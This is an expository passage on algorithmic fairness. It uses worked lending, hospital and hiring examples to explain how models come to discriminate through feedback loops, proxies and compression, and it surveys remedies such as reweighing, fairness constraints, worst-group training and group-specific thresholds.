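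A model that makes decisions also affects what the next model can learn. Suppose 85% of the people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and the bank lends to a group only if more than 80% of its past loans were repaid. If the bank has made 100 loans to the larger group, there is an 11% chance that the recorded rate will be 80% or lower by bad luck. If it has made only ten loans to the smaller group, the chance is 46%. New loans will correct a recorded rate that is too high, but if the rate is 80% or lower, the bank stops lending to the group and never sees the repayments that would show its mistake, so a temporary shortage of data can exclude the group permanently.

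Hellström and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop in policing. Areas with more police tend to record more arrests, so a model trained on arrests may send more police there. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but one has 60 patrols and the other 40, and recorded crime is proportional to patrols. A model that distributes patrols in proportion to recorded crime will keep sending 60 to the first district. Ten years of records will seem to confirm that the first district has more crime. If the police instead move ten patrols a month to the district with more recorded crime, the other district will have no patrols after four months.

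More data from the same process cannot correct these errors, because it still leaves out the people the bank refused and the crimes no patrol saw.

### When a group becomes a shortcut

If every photograph of a snowmobile in a training set also contains snow, a model may learn to rely on the snow and fail to recognise a snowmobile indoors. Hellström and colleagues use this example to illustrate unbalanced data. A model can use a protected attribute as a shortcut in the same way if a group and an outcome occur together in the training data.

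Suppose a hospital trains a model on equal numbers of X-rays from two groups. It took group A's X-rays on its wards, where half the patients had a certain illness, and group B's at routine check-ups, where a tenth did. In both groups, a faint shadow appears in 40% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, so the shadow doubles the odds of illness. Of the patients with a shadow in the training data, 67% are therefore ill in group A (odds of 2 to 1) but only 18% in group B (odds of 2 to 9). A model that can recognise the groups will learn both figures.

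The hospital then uses the model in a clinic where 30% of each group is ill. A patient with a shadow now has a 46% chance of being ill in either group (odds of 6 to 7). The model overestimates the risk for group A and underestimates it for group B, so it will tend to raise false alarms in A and miss illness in B.

More X-rays collected in the same way would only reproduce the misleading figures. Adding X-rays of group A from check-ups and of group B from the wards would help, because it would break the link between group and illness in the data.

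The same pattern in training data can have different causes. Johnson considers a dataset in which older people are mostly bad with computers. The researchers may have collected it at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of a care home, or the person who labelled the data may have been prejudiced. The pattern may also be real, and may itself result from discrimination in society. Jones and Glocker argue that opposing causal explanations can fit any training set equally well, so every method of measuring or reducing bias relies on assumptions about how the data arose. Each method also relies on an ethical judgement about which influences are unfair.

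### Why deleting the attribute leaves its influence in place

Deleting the protected attribute from the records does not always prevent discrimination. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, but it still disadvantaged Black patients.

Suppose 1,000 equally creditworthy people applied to a bank for loans in the past. Its loan officers approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B, regardless of where the applicants lived. The bank now trains a model to predict the officers' decisions. It deletes group membership from the records but keeps each applicant's district, which is a proxy for group membership.

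| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in the north | 450 | 50 |
| Applicants in the south | 50 | 450 |
| Approved in the north | 360 | 20 |
| Approved in the south | 40 | 180 |
| Average score, model that knows the group | 80% | 40% |
| Average score, model that knows only the district | 73% | 47% |

The officers approved 380 of the 500 applicants in the north and 220 of the 500 in the south, so the model gives everyone in the north a score of 76% and everyone in the south 44%. Most of group A lives in the north, so its average score is still 26 percentage points higher than group B's. Deleting the attribute removed about a third of the original 40-point gap. It would remove even less if the model had other features that help to identify the group. More decisions by the same officers would make the two scores more precise but would not bring them closer together.

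The bank could delete the district as well, but Johnson argues that this creates a dilemma she calls the Proxy Problem. Other features can replace a deleted proxy, and discouraging a model from relying on proxies may make it less accurate, because a feature such as the district may also carry real information about repayment.

Deleting the protected attribute can even harm the group it is meant to protect. In the earlier example, the income threshold for repayment is 20,000 for the smaller group and 30,000 for everyone else. A model without access to group membership has to use a single threshold. If 100 members of the smaller group and 900 other people earn between 20,000 and 30,000, the threshold with the fewest errors is 30,000. The bank would then refuse the 100 members of the smaller group, even though they would have repaid.

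Jones and Glocker prove a general limit on methods that remove group information from a network's internal representation. If the people a model is used on resemble those in its training data, removing group information that the model would otherwise have used also removes information relevant to the prediction. Removing group information may help if the link between group and outcome will disappear in use, as it did when the hospital moved its model from the wards and check-ups to the clinic.

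In the proof, accuracy means agreement with the labels, so a loss of accuracy matters only if the labels are worth predicting. A bank, for example, should not mind if deleting an attribute makes its model worse at predicting the decisions of prejudiced loan officers.

### How a model can amplify a skew

The bank's officers approved 80% of group A and 40% of group B. If the bank now approves everyone whose score is above 50%, the model that uses only the district will approve everyone in the north and no one in the south. It will therefore approve 90% of group A and 10% of group B, widening the gap from 40 percentage points to 80. The scores match the officers' approval rates in each district, but the threshold turns a moderate difference in scores into opposite decisions for the two districts.

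Models that give a single answer can amplify a skew in the same way. Johnson describes an algorithm that classifies a new case by a vote among the most similar past cases. Suppose 70% of the older people in its data are bad with computers, and age is the only feature. If the algorithm uses one randomly chosen past case of the same age, it will classify 70% of older people as bad with computers. If it uses five, the figure rises to 84%, and with 51 it is over 99%. Using more cases also lowers the error rate for older people, from 42% with one case to about 30% with 51. A developer who wants the fewest errors will therefore choose the version that amplifies the skew most.

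Amplification also depends on how much the model can tell from each case. Hellström and colleagues cite research in which the label "cooking" appeared disproportionately often with women, and give a simple measure of such a skew:

b = pictures of women cooking / pictures of women or men cooking

Suppose 670 of 1,000 cooking pictures show women, so the share of women, b, is 0.67. A model can identify the person's sex in 80% of the pictures of each sex, and it guesses "woman" for the rest because that is usually right. It will label 736 people as women, which raises b to 0.74, and all 66 of its mistakes will be men labeled as women.

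More pictures of the same kind would not change this. Clearer pictures would reduce the number of guesses. If the model output a 67% probability for unclear pictures instead of a single answer, it would not amplify the skew.

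## Telling unavoidable bias from discriminatory bias

Mislabelled diagnoses and prejudiced loan officers are causes of discrimination that people can look for and often change. The argument that discrimination by models can't be helped ignores such causes. It has four steps:

1. A model cannot learn from examples without bias.
2. So nobody can remove bias from a learned model.
3. Discrimination is a form of bias.
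4. So nobody can remove discrimination from a learned model.

Mitchell's argument supports step 1 if "bias" means inductive bias, but step 3 is about a tendency that wrongs people. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) compares two philosophical theories that match these meanings. The functional account, which Johnson and Louise Antony defend, defines a bias as whatever leads from inconclusive evidence to a definite conclusion, and such a bias need not be bad. For example, the human visual system interprets shading as if light came from above, so shaded circles on a flat page look like bumps and hollows. Thomas Kelly's norm-theoretic account defines a bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, so a bias is always bad in some way. Step 1 is true on the functional account, but Mitchell's argument doesn't show that a learner has to violate a norm.

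The argument still fails if "bias" has its functional sense throughout. Discrimination is then a form of bias, but step 2 shows only that a model must keep some bias, and step 4 holds only if it must keep this particular one. Everybody has to eat something, but it doesn't follow that anybody has to eat meat. Likewise, if a lender wrongs young people by refusing applicants who have only a guarantor, it can favour a rule that accepts such applicants and still have an inductive bias.

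Developers have to choose some inductive bias, and in most real uses any choice will fit some people badly. Accepting the standard settings is also a choice, so developers cannot defend a model by claiming that it has no bias. But the need to choose does not determine who suffers the errors, how many there are, or whether someone could have prevented them with reasonable effort.

In *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, Emory and Grossman come close to making the four-step argument. They write that bias "cannot simply be removed" from a working system, because the system needs "tendency bias", such as autocorrect's preference for "the" over "teh". They also call discriminatory bias a type of tendency bias. But they don't conclude that discrimination is inevitable. They think developers may be able to reduce it, but compare the task to solving a Rubik's cube,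 where work on one face can disturb the others.

### Which symmetry does the model break?

Kelly also noticed that people can call a coin biased without criticising it. A biased coin breaks the symmetry between heads and tails, and he suggests that typical bad biases break symmetries too. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2024) adopt this idea and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They reject the broader definition "deviation from a standard" because it would make every crime a bias.

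Most AI biases can be divided into three types, and a system can have one type without the others. An error bias is a mismatch between a model and the thing it represents, such as scores that put everyone's chance of repayment ten percentage points too low. An inequality bias is unequal treatment of different groups. A process bias is a departure from an ideal way of reasoning, such as the rules of probability.

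Waters and Honenberger also count unequal treatment of theories as inequality bias, so the category includes both inductive bias and racial bias. Someone could therefore repeat the four-step argument using only inequality biases. It fails for the same reason, because learning requires treating rules unequally, which does not necessarily mean treating people unequally.

The published version of *AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) instead lists three ways in which an asymmetry can be bad: it can misrepresent something, treat people unfairly or violate an ideal of reasoning. This is an improvement because it separates finding an asymmetry from objecting to it. The paper's advice often depends on the model's purpose. For example, loan records from 1931 to 2023 reflect discrimination against women and non-white borrowers. These records are acceptable for describing the past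 but may be an unfair basis for predicting who will repay now.

The symmetry account also explains Emory and Grossman's two weighted dice. Both dice break the symmetry between the six faces. The gambler's die also breaks the symmetry between the players, who expect equal chances, while the classroom die helps every student equally. Emory and Grossman attribute the difference to purpose, transparency and alignment with legitimate goals. These matter, but they are not enough to rule out discrimination. A lender that openly charged women more to make a profit would have a legitimate goal and a transparent policy but still be discriminating.

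However, the account does not determine which symmetry matters most. Calibration within groups and equal false positive rates are both symmetries, and COMPAS satisfied the first but not the second. People can use the account to state their disagreement, but they need other arguments to resolve it.

### Can an accurate model discriminate?

Emory and Grossman claim that all discriminatory bias is statistical bias, in their broad sense of the term. If they are right, a model that matches the real world cannot discriminate.

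Suppose an employer wants to avoid hiring people who will take a long parental leave within two years, and 20% of female applicants will take such leave, compared with 5% of male applicants. A model trained on complete and correct records gives every woman a score of 20% and every man 5%, and the employer rejects anyone who scores above 15%. The scores are accurate, but the employer rejects all the women, including the 80% who would not take such leave. Emory and Grossman explain that courts recognise disparate treatment, in which decisions "intentionally disadvantage legally protected groups". This policy fits that description, which does not require statistical error.

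If the employer deletes sex from the records and nothing else in them reveals it, everyone scores 12.5% and the employer rejects nobody. The average squared error rises from 0.104 to 0.109, so the model that does not discriminate is less accurate.

This employer wants to avoid the cost of parental leave, and the model predicts leave correctly. The objection is to using the prediction to refuse women jobs. A defender of the claim could answer that the model predicts the wrong thing, because parental leave is a poor measure of how good an employee someone is. That answer works for the hospital model that predicted costs instead of needs, but not for this model, which predicts what the employer wants to know. Calling every unfair decision a statistical error would make the claim true by definition.

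Using a protected attribute is not always wrong. A doctor who considers a patient's sex when prescribing a drug may give both men and women a more suitable dose. But an employer who denies women jobs because of something most of them won't do puts women at a disadvantage. Philosophers disagree about whether this also violates a right to be treated as an individual.

### A simple rule that fails a rare group

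Ignoring a protected attribute can also cause harm, as in the example with two income thresholds. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* cites the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice as much as they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity among researchers who treated male metabolism as the standard.

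A learning algorithm can make the same mistake. Suppose it has records of 950 men who need 10 mg of a drug and 50 women who need 5 mg. To keep rules simple, it adds a penalty equal to 60 errors for each extra condition in a rule. Giving everyone 10 mg causes 50 errors, while giving women a separate dose causes none but adds the penalty of 60. The algorithm therefore chooses the single dose, which is wrong for every woman.

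The algorithm would choose separate doses if the penalty were 40 or if the records included 100 women. So although it needs some preference between rules, a preference that harms these women is avoidable. But a lower penalty would also make the algorithm accept more accidental patterns. For example, if 45 patients born in March happened to need an unusual dose, it would now adopt a special rule for people born in March.

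Giving everyone 5 mg is just as simple, so simplicity alone does not explain why women, rather than men, got the wrong dose. The algorithm in this example favours men because the records include more of them, whereas in Johnson's account of Ambien, researchers favoured men by treating them as the standard patients.

### Do values enter learning itself?

Johnson uses the Ambien case to argue more broadly that values are part of how algorithms learn, even if the engineers are perfect and have no selfish motives. Like Mitchell, she holds that learning requires assumptions beyond the data. Defenders of value-free science permit only assumptions that promote truth, such as a preference for theories that are simple or consistent with accepted ones.

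Following the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that nobody can separate these preferences from social values. If accepted theories contain prejudices about women, a preference for consistency with those theories protects the prejudices, while a preference for novelty helps scientists escape them. To choose between the two, scientists have to consider what the theory is for, which is partly a social question.

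Johnson also argues that how accurate a program needs to be depends on how bad its mistakes would be, which is an ethical question. A program that detects human shapes with 75% accuracy may be good enough to switch on office lights but not to steer a self-driving car. One reply is that a model can output a probability and leave the decision to somebody else. Johnson answers that risk scores influence judges in practice. She accepts that calculating probabilities might still be free of values, but thinks that models restricted to this role would have very limited uses.

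In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg responds that Johnson's argument about separating values is hasty, because engineers can have factual reasons for an inductive bias. In 1989, for example, researchers designed a network for reading handwritten digits to detect small local shapes and largely ignore shifts in position, because they knew these shifts don't change which digit an image shows. Hume's problem means that such assumptions may have no ultimate justification, but Sterkenburg points out that social values wouldn't provide one either.

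Sterkenburg agrees that other considerations also affect the design. For instance, the standard training method cannot minimise a count of errors, so the researchers used squared loss. He leaves open whether such practical choices involve values in Johnson's sense. He does not assess the argument from risk, which he says people generally consider the strongest. The bank's 80% threshold depends on how much a default costs the bank, which supports that argument.

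Sterkenburg's account is more precise about where values enter, but neither view implies that discrimination is inevitable. If values influenced a design, developers with different values could have designed it differently. People can also check whether any factual beliefs behind a design are true of each group. For example, the belief that one dose suits everyone was testable in 1992.

### Compression and its uneven losses

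Developers compress models to make them cheaper or small enough for a phone, but learning does not require compression. They can prune a network by removing weights or whole layers, or quantise it by storing the weights less precisely. Overall accuracy often hardly changes, but the errors can shift between groups.

For *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Removing 95% of the weights reduced accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table shows approximate error rates for each sex, calculated from the percentage increases reported in the paper.

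| | Men, full network | Men, pruned | Women, full network | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others wrongly classed as blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond people missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the false positive rate, which rose by half among men but only 6% among women. They link this to the rarity of blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training set. But the false positives were men who aren't blond, and such men were not rare. The share of blond people the model missed rose more among women than men, and total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes. So these results do not show that pruning consistently increased the inequality between men and women.

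There is better evidence that networks do worse on rare cases in general. The researchers compared 30 compressed networks with 30 full ones and identified the images that the two sets usually classified differently. Rare attributes were over-represented among these images, and even the full networks classified only about half of them correctly. Auditors can use this method to find difficult cases without knowing anyone's sex or race.

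An average can also hide harm to a large group. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed two of the 32 layers in the audio part of a speech recognition system. The share of words it got wrong fell from 21.6% to 21.1% overall but rose from 27.2% to 28.1% for Black speakers, who supplied about 30% of the test recordings. With eight layers removed, the gap between the error rates for Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points, although the ratio stayed at about two to one. In other recordings, gaps between accents did not clearly widen.

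Lightweight fine-tuning then lowered the error rate for every group, but by a larger proportion for Asian speakers than for Black speakers, so the ratio between their error rates grew. Undoing the fine-tuning to restore the old ratio would be levelling down, because it would raise the error rate for every group.

Results for quantised language models are mixed. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantised versions of ten models. On some tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even though the overall bias score did not change significantly. Measured bias rose by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that quantisation mostly did not widen gaps between groups, but increased unfairness on measures based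 on generated text.

Developers therefore have to test a compressed model on each group, and Kolluri and colleagues recommend making the error rate of the worst-served group an explicit criterion. A developer who can afford to run the full model can avoid the harm from compression. Whether the saving justifies the harm depends on the use. A few more mistakes about hair colour may not matter, but mistakes in transcribing job interviews could keep people from getting jobs.

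### Diagnosing a gap between groups

If a model makes more errors about one group, the developer needs to find out why before choosing a remedy. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is irreducible error. Bias is error that arises when the model's average prediction, over all the training samples it might have received, differs from the best possible prediction. Variance is error that arises because predictions change from one training sample to another.

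Suppose 90% of applicants with a certain record repay. Trained on one sample of past loans, a model gives them a score of 60%, and trained on another equally likely sample, it gives them 80%. Its average score is 70%, so under squared loss

noise = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

bias = (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04

variance = ((0.6 − 0.7)² + (0.8 − 0.7)²)/2 = 0.01

These add up to 0.14, the model's average squared error for these applicants. Averaging each part over everyone in a group shows where the group's errors come from, as in this invented example:

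| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.03 | Better features |
| Bias | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | A model that can fit both groups |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | More examples from group B |
| Total | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 | |

Unlimited data of the same kind would remove the variance and reduce the gap from 0.10 to 0.06. A more flexible family of rules could then reduce it to 0.03. The bank would need more informative features about group B to close the remaining 0.03 without making predictions worse for group A. The same division works for counts of right and wrong answers, but the parts then need extra weights.

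Like Than's theorem about the task, a proof by Chen and colleagues shows that when noise is unequal, a developer without new information must choose between unequal errors and worse predictions. Even the best possible model, which has no bias or variance in this sense, leaves a gap in errors. If the bank could cheaply close that gap but refuses, the gap may be wrongful, which would be another case of discrimination without a systematic error in the model.

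Developers can estimate variance by retraining the model on random parts of the data. Noise and bias are harder to separate, because nobody knows the best possible prediction. However, two models tested on the same people face the same noise, so any difference between their errors must come from bias and variance. Developers can also train on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

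error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of examples from the group, and δ is the noise and bias that would remain with unlimited data. The first term shrinks as n grows.

Chen and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts from census data whether people earn more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Judging by the curves, though, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would probably remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the recorded features may explain men's salaries better than women's in these jobs, and that finer job categories could help.

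In one study, a model that predicted book ratings from the text of reviews had a higher error for books by women. The researchers estimated that more data on the less represented sex might close the gap entirely.

Reducing one source of error can increase another. In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each of two groups increased errors in both, because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

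This diagnosis assumes that the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis. In the earlier underdiagnosis example, the model gave ill patients in group B a 75% chance of illness because a quarter of their labels were wrong. It has no bias or variance relative to the records. The method would count the false labels as noise of 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19 and lead the hospital to look for better features, when it needs to correct its labels.

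The method can also miss discrimination. If loan officers approved everyone in group A and refused everyone in group B, a model trained on their decisions could predict them perfectly. Noise, bias and variance would all be zero in both groups, yet the model would refuse everyone in group B. To detect this, the bank would have to compare the officers' decisions with other evidence of who can repay, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' costs with their illnesses.

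## Correcting the data, the training and the decision thresholds

Developers can reduce discrimination by changing the data, the training objective, or how scores become decisions. Changes to training and thresholds usually rely on the existing labels, so a developer who suspects that the labels are wrong has to start with the data.

### Repairing the data

Sometimes the best correction is to train the model on a different label. In the hospital programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, predicting chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. But a new label can also be flawed. Medical records, for example, list only diagnosed conditions, so a group with less access to care can look healthier than it is.

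An audit can find labels that are wrong more often for one group. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes a hypothetical survey in which each researcher visits hospitals in one region and records whether patients are anxious. If the researcher near Eindhoven diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, a model will learn that people there are more anxious. Having two researchers assess the same patients would reveal the difference.

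A hospital could similarly ask specialists to re-read 400 randomly chosen X-rays from each group, all from patients whose records say they are healthy. Suppose the specialists find illness in 4 of group A's X-rays and 40 of group B's. Then about 1% of the patients recorded as healthy in group A are ill, and about 10% in group B, give or take 3 percentage points. The hospital can use the corrected labels to choose its threshold, even if it can't re-read every X-ray. But the audit will miss any errors that the specialists tend to make.

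Collecting more cases helps most when a group's errors come from a shortage of examples, and Chen and colleagues' learning curves can help to show whether they do. A bank can learn whether people it has always refused would repay only by lending to some of them. Suppose the bank has stopped lending to a group after a few early defaults and now makes 100 test loans. As before, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4. If 85 people repay, the bank makes a profit of 25. If only 60 repay, it loses 100, and 40 borrowers have defaulted on loans they would not otherwise have received.

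### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders also propose a correction for cases where past decisions favoured one group. Reweighing leaves the records unchanged but makes some of them count more in training. Each person's weight is

weight = (people in the group × people with the label) / (all people × people in the group with the label)

Suppose an employer has records of 100 past applicants. It hired 30 of the 50 men and 10 of the 50 women, or 40 people in total. The weight for each woman it hired is (50 × 40)/(100 × 10) = 2.

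| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Women, refused | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men, hired | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, refused | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |

The weighted hiring rate is 40% for both sexes. The algorithm then minimises the weighted loss, in which a mistake about a hired woman counts three times as much as one about a hired man.

Reweighing can work even when the finished model does not use the protected attribute. In the earlier example of prejudiced loan officers, a model that used only the applicants' districts still gave group A an average score 26 percentage points higher. After reweighing, the approval rate is 60% in both districts, so the gap disappears.

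But reweighing has no effect if another feature completely explains the decisions. Suppose 30 of the men and 10 of the women had a certain qualification, and the employer hired only those 40 people. Reweighing doesn't change the labels, so every qualified person is still labelled "hired", and a model that fits the records will still select 60% of men and 20% of women. The employer would have to ask whether the job needs the qualification.

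Some learning algorithms cannot use weights (Bantilan, 2017, *Themis-ml*). For these algorithms, Kamiran and Calders suggest duplicating some records and removing others until the groups have the same hiring rate. They found that choosing borderline cases worked better than choosing at random. A more intrusive method, which they call massaging, changes the labels. In the example, it would relabel the 10 most promising refused women as hired and the 10 least promising hired men as refused.

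They tested these methods on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. An ordinary decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, predicted a high income for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. Deleting sex from the data left the gap at 16.7 points. When the tree could use sex, duplicating and removing borderline cases reduced the gap to 3.3 points, and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. On Dutch census data, however, deleting sex reduced the gap from 34.9 points to 17.9.

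These accuracy figures measure agreement with the recorded labels, so they can be misleading if the labels reflect prejudice. Suppose a model copies the employer's 100 decisions perfectly. To hire men and women at equal rates while still hiring 40 people, it would have to change at least 20 of those decisions. Its accuracy would fall to 80%, but if the employer had been prejudiced, some of the 20 changes would be corrections. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process. Anyone who uses reweighing already assumes that the difference in past hiring rates should not carry over into future decisions.

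### Training under a fairness constraint

Instead of changing the data, developers can limit the gap between groups during training. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the model that solves

minimise error, subject to gap ≤ c

The gap could be a difference in approval rates or in error rates, and c is the largest difference the developer will accept. To solve this, the method adds a penalty to the error:

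error + λ × (gap − c)

In each round, the method trains an ordinary model using the current value of λ, which determines how heavily each possible mistake counts. It then raises λ if the gap exceeds the limit and lowers it if the gap is below the limit. With several groups, each limit has its own λ. The method stops when neither a different model nor different values of λ would change the total by more than a small amount.

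The result is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 20 percentage points, while another has an error rate of 16% and no gap. If c is 5 points, the developer can use the first model for a random quarter of applicants and the second for the rest. The expected gap is then 5 points and the expected error rate is 14.5%, lower than the 16% from using the second model for everyone. But two applicants with identical records may get different decisions.

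This method can't enforce calibration, because its limits can't compare people grouped by the prediction they receive. It also can't satisfy conflicting criteria. Error rates are measured against the labels, so limiting differences in them assumes that the labels are correct. A limit on approval rates doesn't depend on the labels, but the method still minimises error measured against them.

### Training for the worst-served group

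Another option is to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use the objective

minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ

where each L is the average loss within one group. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.05 for 90% of people and 0.30 for the other 10%, while another has losses of 0.10 and 0.15. Ordinary training prefers the first model, whose average loss is 0.075 rather than 0.105. Worst-group training prefers the second, because its highest loss is 0.15 rather than 0.30.

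This objective made little or no difference to large networks trained in the usual way in two of the study's three tasks. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it already satisfies both objectives, even if it does badly on new cases from a rare group. The researchers stopped training early or added a strong penalty on large weights so that the network could no longer fit every example.

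One task, also used in the compression study by Hooker and colleagues, was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs. The groups were combinations of sex and hair colour, and blond men were the smallest. With the usual settings, accuracy on new images from the worst-served group was 41.1% for both ordinary and worst-group training. With the strong penalty, it was 37.8% for ordinary training and 86.7% for worst-group training. Average accuracy with the penalty was 95.8% for ordinary training and 93.5% for worst-group training. The model produced by ordinary training with the penalty classified only 40.4% of the worst-served group's images correctly even in the training data.

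Models also tend to do worse on new cases from small groups than on the training examples from those groups. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples from the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. A group with a hundredth as many examples as another gets ten times the addition, which gives it more weight in training.

Worst-group training can be a poor choice when one group has high irreducible error. In the earlier example, the bank's lowest possible error rate was 20% for 1,000 applicants and 5% for the other 9,000. If the objective counts errors, a model that lowers the first group's rate from 20.1% to 20% scores better even if it raises the others' rate from 5% to 19%. It would make 1,260 more mistakes on the larger group to avoid one on the smaller. Wrong labels cause a similar problem, because a group with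 many of them will have a high loss, and training will concentrate on fitting those labels.

### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a neural network combines the numbers that represent an image into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that these numbers can contain the relevant information even when the last layer relies on something misleading.

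Researchers trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using images in which 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. The lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background was 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the lowest accuracy rose to 93.7%. A network trained only on birds against matching backgrounds still reached 94% on grey images, compared with 38.4% on the originals.

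Their method trains a network in the ordinary way, discards the last layer, and trains a new one on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common. The new layer minimises

average loss on the balanced set + α × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

where α controls how strongly the penalty encourages the layer to ignore features it does not need. Only the examples in the small set need a record of each person's group.

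The method can't recover information that the network never learned. In one artificial test, half of each image showed a handwritten digit that always matched the correct answer, and the other half showed a car or a truck. The digit was so much easier to learn that the researchers could not reliably recover the information about the vehicle.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the decision thresholds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose thresholds that minimise the expected loss from mistakes while keeping certain rates equal across groups. Under the criterion it calls equal opportunity, a lender must approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. A stricter criterion, equalised odds, also requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants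 who would default.

The bank's model from the first section meets neither standard, and the bank could respond in several ways:

| Policy | Creditworthy approved, A | Creditworthy approved, B | Defaulters approved, A | Defaulters approved, B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for both | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 375 |
| Equal opportunity, by refusing more of A | 75% | 75% | 42% | 25% | 333 |
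| Equal opportunity, by approving more of B | 90% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 240 |
| Equalised odds | 82% | 82% | 45% | 45% | 291 |

This model gives only two scores, so the bank can't equalise the rates by moving a threshold alone and has to make some decisions at random. To achieve equalised odds, it approves a random 91% of group A's high scorers, all of group B's high scorers and a random 27% of group B's low scorers. With a finer range of scores, equal opportunity needs only one fixed threshold per group, but equalised odds may still require some random decisions.

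Equalised odds limits every group to the error rates achievable for the group the model predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it gives the bank a reason to collect better information about that group. They also argue that their criteria shift the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. In the table, however, part of the burden falls on creditworthy members of group A, whose approval rate drops from 90% to 82% under equalised odds.

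They prove that if the scores are the best possible predictions, adjusting decisions in this way does at least as well as any other method that satisfies the same criterion. If the scores are close to the best possible, the result is too. But the bank has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, which the law may restrict. It also needs accurate records of who repaid to set the thresholds.

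Comparing error rates between groups cannot establish whether a score uses acceptable information. Hardt and colleagues construct two lending cases. In one, the most accurate score uses race, or a stand-in such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it uses only the applicant's wealth, which differs between racial groups and directly affects repayment. The scores, outcomes and groups have exactly the same statistics in both cases, so a test based on error rates has the same result for both. Telling them apart requires knowing what the features mean and what causes people to repay.

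### Levelling down

If the bank chooses the cheapest way to achieve equal opportunity, it will refuse another 75 creditworthy members of group A without helping anyone in group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that methods for enforcing equality often level down in this way. It recommends improving results for the worse-served group instead, for example by setting a minimum standard that every group's results must meet.

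Suppose the bank has to approve at least 85% of creditworthy people in each group. It would keep its approvals in group A unchanged and approve 30 more creditworthy members of group B. Because half of group B's low scorers default, it would also approve 30 more people who default, and its profit would fall to 285. That is 48 less than under the most profitable form of equal opportunity, so a bank that is free to choose has a reason to level down. The minimum standard can also harm the additional borrowers who default.

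Allowing a small gap between groups can reduce levelling down. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, note that requiring exactly equal error rates may keep every group but one below its best possible accuracy. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points made random decisions unnecessary. If the bank accepted the same gap in approvals of creditworthy people, it would refuse 50 more members of group A instead of 75.

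Defenders of equality reply that when places are limited, turning down one person usually makes room for another. If an employer has ten jobs to fill, hiring fewer men means hiring more women, so this choice is not levelling down. The levelling-down objection is strongest where helping one group takes nothing from the other, as when a hospital makes its diagnoses worse for one group just to match those for another.

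Another reply is that an equality requirement encourages lenders to improve their predictions. The 75 extra refusals cost the bank 42 in profit, which it could recover by learning to predict group B's repayments better. But if better information costs more than the bank would gain from it, the bank will keep making the extra refusals.

A third reply applies when the labels are unreliable. If managers have rated men's work too generously, a correction may seem to make decisions about men less accurate when it is only removing an unfair advantage. That reply does not help the bank in the example, because the 75 people would have repaid their loans.

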